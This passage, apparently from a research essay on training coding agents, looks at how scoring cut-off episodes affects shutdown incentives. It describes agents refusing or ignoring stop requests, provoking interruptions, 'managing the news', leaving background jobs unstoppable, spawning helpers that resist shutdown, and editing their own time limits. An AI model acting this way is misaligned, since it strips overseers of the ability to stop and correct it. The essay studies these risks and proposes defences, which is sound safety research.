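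The method would suit coding agents in one respect, since trainers already run eight or ten separate attempts at each task. Estimating m, the best achievable result at each length, would be harder, although Cullen and colleagues say a rough approximation is enough.

### Limits that the agent survives

If the agent can continue after reaching a limit, the loss of reward to compensate for is much smaller. When the context window fills, compaction lets the agent continue from a summary of its earlier work. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the agent has an 80% chance of success. If the summary loses details that reduce this chance to 75%, filling the context lowers the expected reward by 0.05, whereas a cut-off with zero reward would lower it by 0.8.

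But the agent has to learn to write good summaries, and an outcome reward teaches this poorly. *RECAP* (2026) explains that the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and may also depend on further compactions. Each of these summarises the previous summary along with the newer work. If an episode with three compactions fails, training discourages all three summaries, even if only the last one lost something important. *RECAP* therefore adds a separate signal for each compaction.

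*CompactionRL* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to do the work and write the summaries together. The summaries became longer and more detailed when the training update included them, and shrank when it left them out. The agent's reasoning grew during the full version of the training but shrank under ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction. This fits the idea that a hard context limit leads agents to reason less, though the result comes from a single family of training runs. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes methods that train both skills together as immature, hard to get started and poor at generalising.

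Compaction also leaves turn limits and clocks in place, and it gives the agent practice only in carrying on.

When a weight update interrupts an episode, the equivalent remedy is to pause the episode and resume it with the new model, so that it is still graded. This would remove the bias towards short episodes that comes from discarding unfinished ones.

The trainer then has to decide what to do with the part the old model wrote. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to speed up training, some methods leave older segments out of the update. If a forty-minute episode pauses after thirty minutes, the model learns only from the last ten, and the earlier search that found the bug goes unrewarded. The survey warns that nobody has established whether methods that interrupt or shorten episodes work for agent tasks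 whose reward comes late. Pausing an agent's episode would also require keeping its sandbox intact until the episode resumes.

### Putting stop requests into training

None of these methods exposes the agent to requests from a person to stop, so developers could add such requests to some training episodes. Thorstad doubts many of the arguments that agents will resist shutdown, but supports giving them ample experience of shutdown requests in training.

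The trainer needs to score compliance so that stopping doesn't lower the agent's expected reward. One way is to save the episode just before the request to stop and run eight copies from that point without the request. If six of them pass the tests, the expected reward for continuing was about 0.75, so the agent gets 0.75 for stopping and 0 for ignoring the request. With a baseline of 0.75, stopping has an advantage of zero and ignoring the request has an advantage of −0.75. Training then discourages defiance without treating the work before the stop as a failure. This method needs no value model, but running eight extra continuations for every request takes a lot of compute.

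A flat reward of 1 for stopping would be simpler, but an agent with a 30% chance of success would then get more reward if someone interrupted it. The agent can't exploit this in training if the stop requests arrive at random. After training, it might act on a preference for being interrupted and provoke a stop, which is the danger Soares and colleagues describe.

The compensation must also account for any reward the agent gets after the stop, such as a reward for tidying up. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot that checks ages at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people with wristbands. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for honest checking. Their correction subtracts the expected reward from the second job, so the robot gains nothing from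 later sales by handing out extra wristbands. Without a similar subtraction, a coding agent might spend its working time preparing for a handover that is rewarded after the stop.

*Towards shutdownable agents* describes another approach, by Hudson (2025). It changes the training environment so that agents act as if they could refuse shutdown requests without penalty, but accept them when they come. An agent that acts as if it can always refuse has no incentive to prevent a request.

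Training also has to include fake stop requests, or agents may learn to stop for anyone. In Biyani and colleagues' tests without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro both ignored fewer than 10% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench and obeyed fewer than 20% of the fake ones. Episodes with a fake request could be scored as usual, so an agent that stopped would lose the reward for finishing.

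### Who keeps the off switch working?

An agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to make sure that it can be stopped. Soares and colleagues prove this for their version of utility indifference. In their example, an agent writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button takes a little effort. The agent won't make that effort, however small it is and however bad a failed shutdown would be, because the compensation makes up for the bad result.

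The equivalent for a coding agent is a background job that keeps running after the agent stops. Suppose making the job stoppable lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.78, and leaving it running after a stop causes a loss of 1. Full compensation makes a stop worth as much to the agent as carrying on, so the agent compares only the chances of success, 0.80 and 0.78, and doesn't make the job stoppable.

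Soares and colleagues also found that their agent would "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, the only tosses without a shutdown are heads, so the compensation for a shutdown becomes 10. Masking gives an agent a similar incentive to be interrupted when its tests have just failed. Bootstrapping avoids this if the value estimate takes the failed tests into account.

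In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss a fix called *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for two cases, with and without a stop request, and ignores its influence over which one occurs. If the cases have equal weight, leaving the background job unchanged scores 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, while making it stoppable scores 0.78. The agent now prepares for a stop without trying to cause or prevent one. Trainers could approximate this by choosing at random which episodes get a stop request, then checking the sandbox and deducting points, without compensation, for anything still running.

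Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore propose maximising reward under explicit constraints. The agent must shut down properly when asked, ensure that the person would ask whenever shutdown is needed, and never make itself so indispensable that shutdown does harm. They acknowledge that the last two constraints refer to what the person really values, and that a designer who could specify those values would have much less need for a stop button.

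The same-length proposal doesn't fully answer the objection either. One of the researchers concedes, in reply to a question under *Towards shutdownable agents*, that the proposal doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create helpers that resist shutdown. The researcher argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

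The objection matters little for most current training runs, because the program that counts turns is outside the sandbox and works without the agent's cooperation. It matters more when agents start long-running jobs, direct other agents or write the software that is supposed to stop them.

### One model, four scoring rules

Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed earlier to find out which of these incentives agents really learn. Every copy of the model would have the same turn limit and a visible countdown, and only the score for a cut-off would differ. The limit should end perhaps 30% of episodes at the start, so that the scoring rule has something to act on. If agents learn what the rewards favour, the results should look roughly like this:

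| Score for a cut-off | Haste near the limit | Attempts to change the limit | Refusals to stop, if the lesson transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Most | Most | Most |
| Forced submission at 0.5 | Some | Some | Fewer, with more attempts to hand over work |
| Masking, zeros kept in the baseline | Little | Mainly when the work is going well | Mainly when the work is going well |
| Bootstrapping | None beyond sensible pacing | None | No more than before training |

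Each rule would need several runs with different random seeds. For bootstrapping, the researchers would let a sample of cut-off episodes continue to the end and compare the results with the value model's estimates. Otherwise they could mistake inaccurate estimates for a flaw in bootstrapping itself.

The replay test described earlier would measure haste. A sandbox with an editable timeout, an instruction not to edit it, and a permitted way to ask for more time could measure attempts to change a limit. During training, the limit should be impossible to edit. Otherwise some copies might edit it by chance and be rewarded for it, and the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

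Researchers comparing scoring rules could use Biyani and colleagues' method to supply the stop requests. They should count agents that silently keep working as well as those that refuse or ask for a delay, and include recorded sessions with real developers, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests. With 300 responses, the estimate of how often Qwen ignored unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench had a margin of error of about five percentage points. The main tests used 3,000 responses per model on each set of tasks, which would be a better sample size for this comparison.

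The most informative result might be that bootstrapping stops agents from changing their limits but they refuse stop requests as often as before. Better scoring of cut-offs then wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to train compliance with stop requests directly.
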